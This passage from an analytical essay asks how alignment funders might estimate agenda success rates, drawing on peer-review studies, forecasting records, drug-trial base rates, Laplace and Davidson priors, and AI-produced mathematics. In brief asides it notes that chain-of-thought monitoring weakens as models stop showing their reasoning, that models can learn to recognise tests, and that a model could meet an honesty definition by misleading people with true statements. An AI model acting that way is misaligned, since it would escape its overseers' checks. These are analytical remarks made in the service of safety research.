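Decisions by NIH staff also distort the comparison. Staff funded about 15 percent of the grants out of order, picking applications they liked over others with better scores, and they negotiated changes to projects before paying for them. A weak application that staff chose and improved still has its original bad score. Li and Agha found that the few grants with scores in the worse half, about 1 percent of the total, did unusually well, as you would expect if staff had chosen them carefully.

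The best evidence on proposals that reviewers would have turned down comes from the 2009 US stimulus bill, which gave the NIH money for projects it wouldn't normally have funded. In a study by Park, Lee and Kim that Clancy describes, a normally funded project had a 7 percent chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5 percent, compared with 4 percent for a stimulus project. Projects that passed the usual bar therefore had about 1.8 times the odds of producing such a paper. That ratio is higher than the 1.15 above, but it compares two large batches of proposals and can't be used to distinguish between two proposals that are both near the bar.

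Lindner and Nakamura also object to judging reviewers by citations. Scientists tend to cite whatever supports their argument, and they cite striking positive results more often than equally sound studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations don't replicate. Judging by citations could therefore make a reviewer who rightly favoured careful work over exciting work look wrong. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH office that runs these reviews, so they had a reason to defend them, but the objection is a good one and applies to alignment too. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders with enthusiasm before anyone knew whether they would help with safety, so a reviewer who predicted their citations would have predicted only that other researchers would adopt them.

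Lindner and Nakamura thought that nobody had run a proper test, which would require funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. An alignment funder could run a small version by awarding a few grants by lottery.

### How much reviewers agree

A score can't predict much if a different reviewer would have given a different score. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better. The result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

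Selection also explains at least part of this. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded all the applications, some immediately and others after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used data on full sets of submissions to show that measuring reviewer agreement only on proposals of similar quality will often give a result of zero.

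The largest study avoids this problem by covering unfunded applications too. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) gives a similar range from earlier work at American and European funders, where the correlation between two reviewers was often 0.2 to 0.4.

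This reliability is the w of the shrinkage rule. If the average proposal scores 50 and one reviewer gives a proposal 90, the best estimate is 57 at the Foundation Dam and 62 at the Cancer Society. More reviewers help, because averaging k independent reviews divides the variance of the error by k. If r is the reliability of one review, the reliability of the average is

w = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The two funders used four to five reviews per application on average, which gives a w of 0.50 for the Foundation Dam and 0.65 for the Cancer Society. An average score of 90 then becomes 70 and 76, respectively. To raise w to 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the Foundation Dam would need 14 reviewers per application and the Cancer Society would need eight. A funder of agent foundations might struggle to find 14 qualified people who didn't work with the applicant.

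Even these values of w are too high, because they are based on agreement between reviewers, which can come from shared bias as well as real quality. If every reviewer dislikes proposals with unfamiliar mathematics, they will agree with each other and could all be wrong.

Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers. Reviewers' personal habits, such as always being harsh, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. So a funder can't reduce disagreement much by hiring greater experts or dropping harsh reviewers. Clearer criteria might help more, though the researchers expected only small gains.

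### The NeurIPS experiments

Machine learning is closer to alignment research than medicine is, and its biggest conference, NeurIPS, has tested its reviewers twice. In 2014, the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, with 22 in common, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted. If they had picked papers at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices. The often-quoted figure of 57 percent comes from an early estimate by Eric Price, published in *The NIPS Experiment* (Computational Complexity, 2014), which assumed that the committees had only about 16 accepted papers in common.

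The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and again each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, also considered a more selective conference. If only the papers chosen as highlights had counted as accepted, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. That overlap is only slightly better than chance, but committees choose highlights partly for broad appeal, which may be more a matter of taste.

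The NeurIPS result suggests that grant decisions also depend heavily on who reviews the applications. The 2021 NeurIPS committees accepted about 23 percent of papers, while UK AISI funded about 7.5 percent of its applicants. If UK AISI's reviewers were like those at NeurIPS, a second panel would have rejected well over half of the 60 funded projects, though its own choices might have been just as good.

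At the same conference, the median author gave their paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26 percent. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers by merit disagreed about a third of the time. A funder who asks applicants to estimate their own chance of success should probably expect estimates that are too high by a similar factor, at least until the applicants have a record of predictions to check.

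Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked which of the 2014 papers had been influential. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Reviewers had also answered a question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers those answers correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which people are also more likely to cite.

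They concluded that NeurIPS reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Li and Agha found roughly the opposite at the NIH, where scores were most informative for the highest-rated applications. Perhaps NIH panels are better at identifying good work because they meet and discuss the leading applications. If alignment reviewers resemble those at NeurIPS, a funder should use them mainly to reject the weakest third or so, and choose among the rest using the category's base rate and the size of the possible benefit.

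Reviewers also miss some of the biggest successes. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers the conference accepted that year. Clancy describes a study of three leading medical journals, which rejected the 14 submissions in its sample that later received the most citations. These mistakes matter most for a funder who expects a few projects to produce most of the value.

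### Funders' own forecasts

Program staff know more about a grant than a reviewer who reads one document and can make more specific predictions. Staff at Open Philanthropy often write down probabilities when they recommend a grant, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined the 743 that had since been marked true or false.

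A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score. If p is the probability given to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by giving every event a probability of either 68 or 32 percent.

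In a talk, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

You compute the first two parts by sorting the predictions into groups by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share, which was close to 50 percent here.

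Open Philanthropy's calibration was very good, except on events that staff called at least 90 percent likely. Only slightly more than half of those happened, though there were just eight of them. Its resolution was much weaker, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The square root of 0.037 is 0.19, so in a typical group of events given similar probabilities, the events happened about 19 percentage points more or less often than the overall 50 percent. Going from 50 to 69 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.25, which would raise a 19 percent prior to 35 percent.

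That is far better than the 1.15 from NIH scores, but staff were predicting much easier things. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee will hire analysts within three months, whether it will have staff in two more European countries, and whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. These questions are mostly about completion and a little about adoption. Someone who can predict well whether a team will hire two postdocs might not be able to judge whether its theory is right.

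Caution is also warranted because forecasters usually scored their own predictions and could choose what to predict. About 600 predictions had come due without being scored true or false, and they may differ from those that were. However, staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more effort, though Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth their time.

GiveWell has a smaller record. In *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its staff reviewed the 198 forecasts they could check out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Their probabilities were somewhat too extreme at both ends. For instance, events they considered 10 to 20 percent likely happened 25 percent of the time. Both the staff and the organisations GiveWell funds also tended to be too optimistic about timing. An alignment funder who pays for research in stages should therefore decide in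 advance whether a milestone that arrives eight months late counts as a failure, since they could otherwise stop funding a good agenda because of an ordinary delay.

All of these forecasts are short-range, and about half of Open Philanthropy's looked no more than two years ahead. It may take ten years or more to find out whether an agenda will be decisive. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts that far ahead and found it hard to learn anything from them. Many were too vague to check. For example, a forecaster in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Most forecasters didn't state how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with.

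For research agendas, that simple method could be to use the category's success rate as the forecast for every agenda. Suppose 19 percent of theory agendas succeed. A forecaster who gives each one a 19 percent chance, without reading any proposals, will get a Brier score of 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.154. A reviewer who scores 0.17 on the same agendas looks better than Open Philanthropy's staff but does worse than this forecaster.

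### Ideas before and after the work is done

Reviewers of a proposal can judge only the idea, which often looks different once someone has tried it. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new one, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea from either a person or a language model. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

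The ratings of the machine's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The first reviewers had therefore systematically overrated the machine's ideas relative to the human ones, and checking whether the reviewers agreed with each other could not have revealed this. The language models of the time may have been good at writing ideas that sounded exciting, and today's models may produce better ideas. But human applicants can also learn what sounds exciting, and a funder who never looks at results wouldn't notice.

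Language models can also forecast research outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The model was right 77 percent of the time on the full test. In language research, where they also asked human experts, the model was right 64 percent of the time and the experts 49 percent, no better than chance.

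The model also got about 64 percent right on new, unpublished ideas, which is a fairer test because the answers couldn't have been in its training data. Accuracy at picking the better of two ideas is close to what discrimination measures, so 0.64 can be used in the formulas above. It gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for a score one standard deviation above average, enough to move a 19 percent prior to 28 percent. Newer models could well do better.

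This kind of forecasting is promising for alignment research that ends in a benchmark result, such as a new way to detect deception. It is less useful for theory, where there may be no benchmark, and it gives little evidence about whether a method that does best on today's tests will still work on much more capable systems. A forecaster trained on published results will also have had very few decisive ones to learn from.

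A funder could instead ask a model to score proposals the way human reviewers do. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* points out that when human reviewers barely agree with each other, no other method can agree with them very closely. A low match with human scores might therefore mean that either the model or the reviewers are bad at scoring proposals. Comparing both sets of scores with what the projects achieved would be more informative.

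### Drug development, where category rates work

Drug companies have the kind of record of project outcomes that alignment funders lack. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo used data on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015 to estimate that 13.8 percent of drug programmes that started human trials ended in approval. The figure was 3.4 percent for cancer and about 33 percent for vaccines against infectious diseases.

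In 2021, the industry group BIO and two partners published newer figures in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, which covers 9,704 programmes. Drugs go through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's decision.

| Step | Share that pass | Chance of eventual approval at the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 15.1% |
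| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulator's decision | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The overall success rate here is 7.9 percent, compared with Wong, Siah and Lo's 13.8 percent, but the rate for cancer drugs, 5.3 percent, is higher than theirs. The two studies cover different years and count differently, so even careful estimates based on thousands of cases can differ by a factor of 1.7. An investor can still use either overall figure, because both put a typical new drug's chance of success well below even.

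BIO's approval rates range from 3.6 percent for urology drugs to 23.9 percent for blood disease drugs, an 8.4-fold difference in odds. The stage a drug has reached matters even more than its disease category. A drug that reaches Phase 3 has about 13 times the odds of approval of a drug starting Phase 1. An investor with a urology drug in Phase 3 shouldn't care much that urology drugs usually fail, because most of those failures happen before Phase 3.

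Several features of drug development make it possible to estimate base rates of success. A regulator decides what counts as success, so companies don't judge their own results. Every drug passes through roughly the same steps, which lets an analyst compare drugs at the same stage. A drug's category depends on the disease it treats, so it is much harder to relabel than a research proposal. Thousands of finished cases are on record, most of them failures. Alignment research has about 70 agendas, mostly unfinished, and no agreed stages, and the people who judge whether an agenda worked are often the people who ran it.

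Alignment funders could agree on a few stages and record how many projects pass each one. For example, the stages could be that a method works on a small model, that an outside team gets the same result on a large one, and that a developer relies on it before releasing a model. Funders could count individual projects because there are many more of them than agendas. If 200 interpretability projects had tried to pass a stage and 25 percent had done so, the margin of error on that rate would be only about 6 percentage points. Funders could eventually use these records to calculate rates for completion and adoption, but not for the last stage, which is whether the method works on systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

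## Whether past success rates apply to an unsolved problem and a changing field

Nobody has yet aligned an AI system more capable than the people overseeing it. By that measure, every category of agenda has a raw success rate of zero. But so does every problem until someone solves it, so a funder needs a way to get a sensible estimate above zero from a record of failures.

### Twenty years without a solution

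The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of this chance was equally likely at the start. After s successes in n attempts, the rule gives

chance of success on the next attempt = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

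Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating the success rate. After three sunrises in three days, it gives an 80 percent chance of another, while the raw rate gives 100 percent. If researchers have worked on alignment for 20 years without a decisive result, and each year counts as an attempt, the rule gives a 1 in 22 chance of a decisive result in the next year.

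Tom Davidson examined this rule in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He found it much too optimistic. For a project that nobody has started, it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, and ambitious research hardly ever goes that well. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting each month as an attempt, rather than each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99 percent.

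Davidson's alternative, which he calls "semi-informative priors", lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. The user also chooses a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failed years,

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule assumes a first-year chance of success of 1 in 2 and one virtual success. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in 100, with the same one virtual success, 20 years of failure lower the estimate for the next year to 1 in 120.

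| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 20 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 22 | 32% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 70 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 120 | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 320 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,020 | 1% |

The starting assumption matters far more than the 20 years of failure. People who agree completely about the field's history can give estimates for next year that differ by a factor of more than 40. The number of virtual successes, v, matters much less. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, changing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimate from 1 in 120 to 1 in 140.

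Davidson chose his starting assumption by looking at several reference classes. He considered the most relevant one to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples of scientific and technological success, which took a median of 75 years, and settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. He called all his reference-class arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Because his list includes only successes, it probably makes research look easier than it is.

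A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests checking the prior by applying it to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or a cure for ageing. A funder who gives alignment a 13 percent chance within ten years should give those technologies similar odds or explain the difference.

Davidson also allowed for the possibility that the goal is impossible. Suppose two funders each start with a 20 percent chance that alignment can never be solved. The first applies Laplace's rule to the other 80 percent, which makes 20 years without a solution very surprising. After those 20 years, this funder's probability that the problem is impossible rises to 84 percent, and the chance of success next year falls to 0.7 percent. The second funder starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, so the same 20 years are unsurprising. The second funder's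 probability of impossibility rises only to 23 percent, and the chance of success next year is 0.6 percent. The two funders nearly agree about next year, but the first thinks alignment is probably impossible, while the second thinks it is probably solvable but will take a long time.

### Attempts that came too early

One objection is that the chance of success isn't the same every year. An alignment researcher in 2006 had no capable language model to experiment on, so a failure then is weak evidence about the chances in 2026. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of Davidson's method, went further, calling the method useless and saying they didn't think it made sense to talk about a "first trial" with a definite probability.

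Davidson agreed that a constant chance is unrealistic. He replied by comparing his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the two approaches gave results within a factor of two of each other, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. He added that the argument wasn't conclusive and he had tried only a few such models.

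The reply is good enough for someone who knows nothing about the steps, but a funder often knows something about them. The Alignment Research Center, for example, has a partial result on one of the four things its plan needs, so its chance of finishing next year must be much lower than this method suggests. Davidson himself noted that his method gives near-term chances that are too high because it ignores how far away the goal still looks.

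Counting in years also ignores how much the field has grown. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 person-years into alignment over 20 years, and 1,000 people will work on it next year. Next year would then add as many person-years as the previous 20 years combined, but a count by calendar year treats it as only one more attempt. Davidson's estimates for AI rose by a factor of two to four when he counted researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. By Silva's count, the number of AI safety papers grew nearly 40-fold in five years, so the same change of units could matter even more for alignment. But counting papers assumes that each new paper is as likely to solve the problem as an earlier one was, which seems generous because most of them address other problems.

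### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, approached the question by asking how much work a problem needs. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but its cost can be estimated fairly well. For many research problems, nobody knows whether a solution will take ten person-years or ten thousand. Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of working on such a problem often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same expected benefit.

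A simple version shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the work required lies somewhere between a and b, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance that researchers have solved the problem after a total effort of R is

chance solved by R = ln(R/a) / ln(b/a)

If a is 1,000 person-years and b is 1,024,000, the range contains ten doublings. After 4,000 person-years without success, eight doublings remain. The next one takes another 4,000 person-years and has a one in eight chance of solving the problem, or about 3 percent per thousand person-years. After 64,000 person-years without success, four doublings remain, so the next one has a one in four chance. But it takes another 64,000 person-years, so each thousand adds only about 0.4 percent.

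In this example, failure raises the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed but lowers the chance that the next grant will. It also gives funders a reason to consider categories that few people have tried. If theory and interpretability were equally likely to contain a solution and equally hard, adding a theorist would help more than adding another interpretability researcher, because there are so few theorists. The weak point is the range, since someone has to choose its upper limit. Davidson's method assumes no such limit, so the chance of success per attempt keeps falling as long as the failures continue.

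The logarithmic rule has another weak point. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the rule follows if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same however much people spend on it. But a new tool can suddenly change the tractability. People who spent 1,000 person-years on a problem before the tool existed may have learned very little about how much work it needs now.

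### Success before a deadline

Alignment research helps only if it arrives before someone builds the system that needs it. Suppose an agenda has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year. Its chance of succeeding is 64 percent over 20 years but 14 percent over three. A funder who used a success rate from a 20-year record to judge an agenda with three years to succeed would overestimate its chance more than fourfold.

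If F is the share of past agendas that succeeded within T years, and the yearly chance is constant, the chance within t years is

chance within t years = 1 − (1 − F)^(t/T)

The chance often isn't constant, and then this correction is too small. A theory agenda that needs five years of groundwork has no chance of succeeding within three, even if 64 percent of such agendas succeed eventually. The three-year limit barely lowers the chance for an evaluation project that usually finishes in a year. So a funder should record whether and when each past agenda succeeded.

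Nobody knows the deadline either. If a funder thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is three years away, a 40 percent chance that it is ten and a 30 percent chance that it is 20, the agenda with a 5 percent yearly chance has a 40 percent chance of succeeding in time. Nearly half of that comes from the 20-year case. Comparing agendas this way tends to favor slow ones, but there is an argument for giving the short deadline extra weight. The field will do much less total work before a near deadline, and when returns are logarithmic, extra work is worth more where other people will have done less.

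### When the methods change

A success rate can also go out of date because the technology changes. In their 2022 series, Hendrycks and Woodside claimed that new methods in machine learning tend to make earlier technical work obsolete, while datasets and trained people remain useful. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came out in 2009, before neural networks dominated computer vision, and became more important afterwards because it provided the labelled data needed to train them.

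The chance that the field will change affects how a funder should value an agenda's output. Suppose an agenda has a 30 percent chance of producing a method worth 10, which developers would need in five years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of a change that makes the method useless, the method has a 59 percent chance of still being useful when developers need it, and the agenda's expected value drops from 3 to about 1.8. A training programme that reliably produces researchers, with a total value of 2, now looks slightly better.

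Alignment research can become less useful even without a new kind of AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, helps less as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Evaluation datasets can also become less useful, because models can learn to recognise a test.

Theorists can argue that their work is less exposed to changes in technology. A theorem about any agent that pursues goals should apply to a system nobody has invented yet, and Wentworth wanted a theory that would cover bacteria as well as machines. That generality is useful only if the theory also applies to something people build. So far neural networks have remained the main technology, which has favoured people who studied them directly. A funder who expects neural networks to remain the main technology should discount interpretability and evaluations less than one who expects a new approach within a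 few years.

### Mathematics with the failures counted

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which could change success rates faster than a new kind of model would. The clearest figures come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000. The company counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those it tried. The rate is 9 percent if partial progress counts.

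Unlike most records of research, this one includes the number of failures. But the rate doesn't hold generally. Leech and colleagues compare it with 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement, and the large gap presumably reflects different problems or more computing per problem.

The work was also cheap. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI got most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, less than half of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

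OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Errors like this are a reason to value the 42 percent of results that came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

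### Agents in the laboratory

The best numbers for empirical work come from inside the same company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents independently finish the tasks researchers give them.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The October average covers kinds of task with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) also highlights this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The tasks changed over the period too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that part of the improvement could come from researchers getting better at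 choosing what to delegate.

More finished tasks don't necessarily mean more discoveries. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but available computing power also grew so much that it is hard to say how much the agents contributed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, interprets the November charts as showing that experiments per researcher have almost levelled off, although researchers' use of agents rose about tenfold from July. If that is right, something other than labour, probably computing power, now limits the number of experiments.

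### Theory or experiments

Theory looks like the category that would gain most from AI labour. A theorist needs little computing power, and a proof checker can catch an AI's errors, so a small team could safely use thousands of agents. The largest theory agendas have about ten people, so this could multiply their labour many times over. A category that failed because it never had enough good mathematicians might then start to succeed, and its past success rate would be much too low an estimate of its chances.

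Empirical researchers have no equivalent of a proof checker. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes case studies in which agents rewrote scientific programs. In one, they cut the time a genetics tool took to run a job from 1,610 seconds to 27. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented mistakes with full confidence. In alignment, such a mistake could be a monitor that appears to detect deception but only detects a certain style of writing.

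The case for empirical work is that most of it already consists of tasks agents are good at. A team that tests a new monitor has to prepare data, watch training runs and compare scores, and an agent that does half of this lets the team try more monitors. Developers can also use a working monitor immediately. By contrast, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who teaches a course on alignment theory, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in the papers. On the three measures of success, the proofs are complete, but adoption still depends on someone understanding them.

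On balance, AI should raise completion rates for both categories, and probably more for theory. Its effect on adoption seems more likely to favour empirical work, at least for now. These judgements could soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Faster research also brings the deadline closer. The Rundown AI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this, though it had no controlled experiment. Suppose AI doubles an alignment agenda's yearly chance of success from 5 to 10 percent but also cuts the time available from ten years to five. The chance of success in time rises only from 40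 to 41 percent. If the yearly chance rises only to 7.5 percent, the chance of success in time falls to 32 percent.

### Proving a theorem and choosing the right one

The 4,000 mathematics problems had agreed statements, which much of alignment theory lacks. Mathematicians had already decided what would count as a solution, whereas a theorist who wants to prove that an AI is honest must first define honesty.

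One possible definition of honesty is that a model never asserts something it represents internally as false. An AI might prove that a certain training method always produces models that meet this definition, and Lean might accept every step. But even with a correct proof, the model would still be dangerous if it met the definition by having no clear internal representation of the truth, or by misleading people with carefully chosen true statements. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people have to judge whether that statement captures what they wanted.

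Suppose a theory project has a 5 percent chance of choosing the right definition and a 20 percent chance of then proving what it needs. Its chance of success is 1 percent. If AI raises the chance of a proof to 80 percent, the chance of success rises to 4 percent, and even a perfect prover couldn't raise it above 5 percent. The team would complete four times as many theorems, so a funder who used completed theorems as evidence of progress would greatly overestimate how much progress the team had made.

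Quick and easy proofs could also help researchers choose between definitions. A theorist could ask an AI what follows from a definition and abandon it the same day if the consequences are absurd. If the team can try ten definitions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 40 percent. With an 80 percent chance of a proof, the project's chance of success becomes 32 percent, provided the team can recognise the right definition. If it can't, and picks one of the ten at random, the chance is still 4 percent.

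It is unclear whether people will keep the job of choosing what to research. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

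Nobody seems to have published a count like OpenAI's for alignment theory. The 60 projects that UK AISI funded could provide one. The institute could ask its theory grantees for every precisely stated problem they hope to solve, give the list to a strong model, and publish the failures along with the successes. This would also help with the next round of grants. If a model can solve a proposal's central problem in an afternoon, the institute doesn't need to pay someone two years' salary to solve it. If most proposals had no precisely stated problem, the institute would learn that proof-finding AI won't help those projects much yet.

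### Giving old cases less weight

A funder doesn't have to choose between trusting the old record and throwing it away. A past agenda can count as part of a case. Statisticians call a prior built like this a power prior. If yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and wᵢ is the weight on each case, the formula with ten extra cases becomes

prior = (Σ wᵢyᵢ + 10 × overall rate) / (Σ wᵢ + 10)

The funder can weight cases by age. With a half-life of five years, a ten-year-old case counts as a quarter of a case. Suppose that six of the 12 theory agendas in the invented record ended this year and the other six ended ten years ago. The 12 cases then count as 7.5. If the one success is recent, the prior for theory rises from 19 to 24 percent. If the success is old, the prior hardly changes, because the funder discounts the success along with the old failures.

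Davidson's method does something similar by ignoring failures before a chosen start date. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, moving the start from 20 years ago to five years ago changes the estimate only from 1 in 120 to 1 in 105. Under Laplace's rule, the same move changes it from 1 in 22 to 1 in 7. Discounting old failures matters most to people who started out optimistic and lowered their estimates because of those failures.

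Age is a crude guide, however, because some old failures are still informative. Suppose four of the 11 theory failures happened because nobody could prove the main theorem, and seven because the theorem turned out not to matter for real systems. AI that proves theorems justifies counting each of the first four as a quarter of a failure, but the other seven should keep their full weight. The prior for theory then rises only from 19 to 22 percent.

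Choosing weights case by case also makes it easy for a funder to raise the prior of a favourite category. To limit this, the funder can write down the weighting rule before calculating any priors, and apply it to successes as well as failures. For example, a funder who discounts old theory failures because AI can now find proofs should also discount old evaluation successes because models can now recognise tests. Halving the weight of all ten evaluation agendas in the invented record would lower that category's prior from 46 to 41 percent.
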